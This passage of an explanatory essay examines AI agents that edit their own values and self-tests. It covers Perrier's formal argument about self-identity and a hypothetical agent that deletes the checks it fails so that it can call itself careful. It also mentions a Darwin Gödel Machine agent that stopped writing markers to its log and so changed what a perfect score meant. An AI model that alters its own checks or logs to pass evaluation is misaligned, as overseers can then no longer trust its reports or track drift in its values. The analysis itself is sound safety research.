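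Memory also makes testing before release less informative, because it is hard to simulate months of experience in which each event depends on earlier ones. The post suggests repeating a small amount of character training at regular intervals during use to reinforce the model's intended values. The software in the main experiment by Liang and colleagues more simply restored the original text of the agent's values before every session. This prevents any lasting change to the text, but it also discards good revisions, and it doesn't reset the agent's saved notes and code, where a conclusion about what matters could survive.

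### Is it still the same system?

Asking whether an agent has kept its values requires identifying the later agent as the same one. Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that this becomes difficult when a system can edit the tests it uses to recognize and evaluate itself. Every modification requires something to stay fixed while it happens. If the system can change that too, whether it remains the same system depends on what an outside observer chooses to treat as fixed.

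Suppose an agent describes itself as careful if it passes at least 80% of ten checks. It passes seven, so it isn't careful by its own standard. An update then deletes two of the checks it fails. The agent now passes seven out of eight, or 87.5%, and describes itself as careful, although its behavior hasn't changed.

Perrier represents such cases with three operations on the system's possible states: an update $U$, a test $D$ that tells features apart, and a self-description $R$ that the system builds from its tests. The expression $[U, D] = UD - DU$ is zero when the order of updating and testing makes no difference. If the update changes the tests, the order usually matters, and the effect carries over to the self-description. In the simple case where $R$ applies the test twice,

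$$[U, D^2] = [U, D]\,D + D\,[U, D]$$

If $[U, D]$ is not zero, the right side usually isn't either, so describing and then updating gives a different result from updating and then describing. But the two terms cancel if, for example, applying $D$ twice returns every state to where it started. Perrier proves a general version, with exceptions of the same kind, for any self-description formed by adding and multiplying tests with operations that commute with the update.

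The mathematics shows that changing a system's standards generally disrupts its description of itself. It doesn't show that the system's goals change, or that nobody can track them. Perrier points out that ordinary software's identity already depends on external evidence such as version records. The argument therefore applies most strongly to a system whose own account is the only evidence of what it used to be.

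The Darwin Gödel Machine is a borderline case. Perrier cites it once as a system whose identity is secure because its benchmark stays fixed, and elsewhere as a system that can alter its own tests. Both can be true. The agent that stopped writing markers to its log changed what a perfect score meant, even though the checking program stayed the same.

Whether an agent that edits its values remains the same agent depends on the standard used. In the ALE-Bench experiment, the language model and the invariants were the same in every session, so by that standard a single agent persisted throughout, though judged by the text of its values it may have become a different one. Tiling has the same difficulty because it depends on a fixed list of key properties. If an agent can edit the list, each generation may approve the next while the last has little in common with the first. Comparing each new version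 with a copy of the original list that the agents cannot change, and not only with the version before it, would reveal this.
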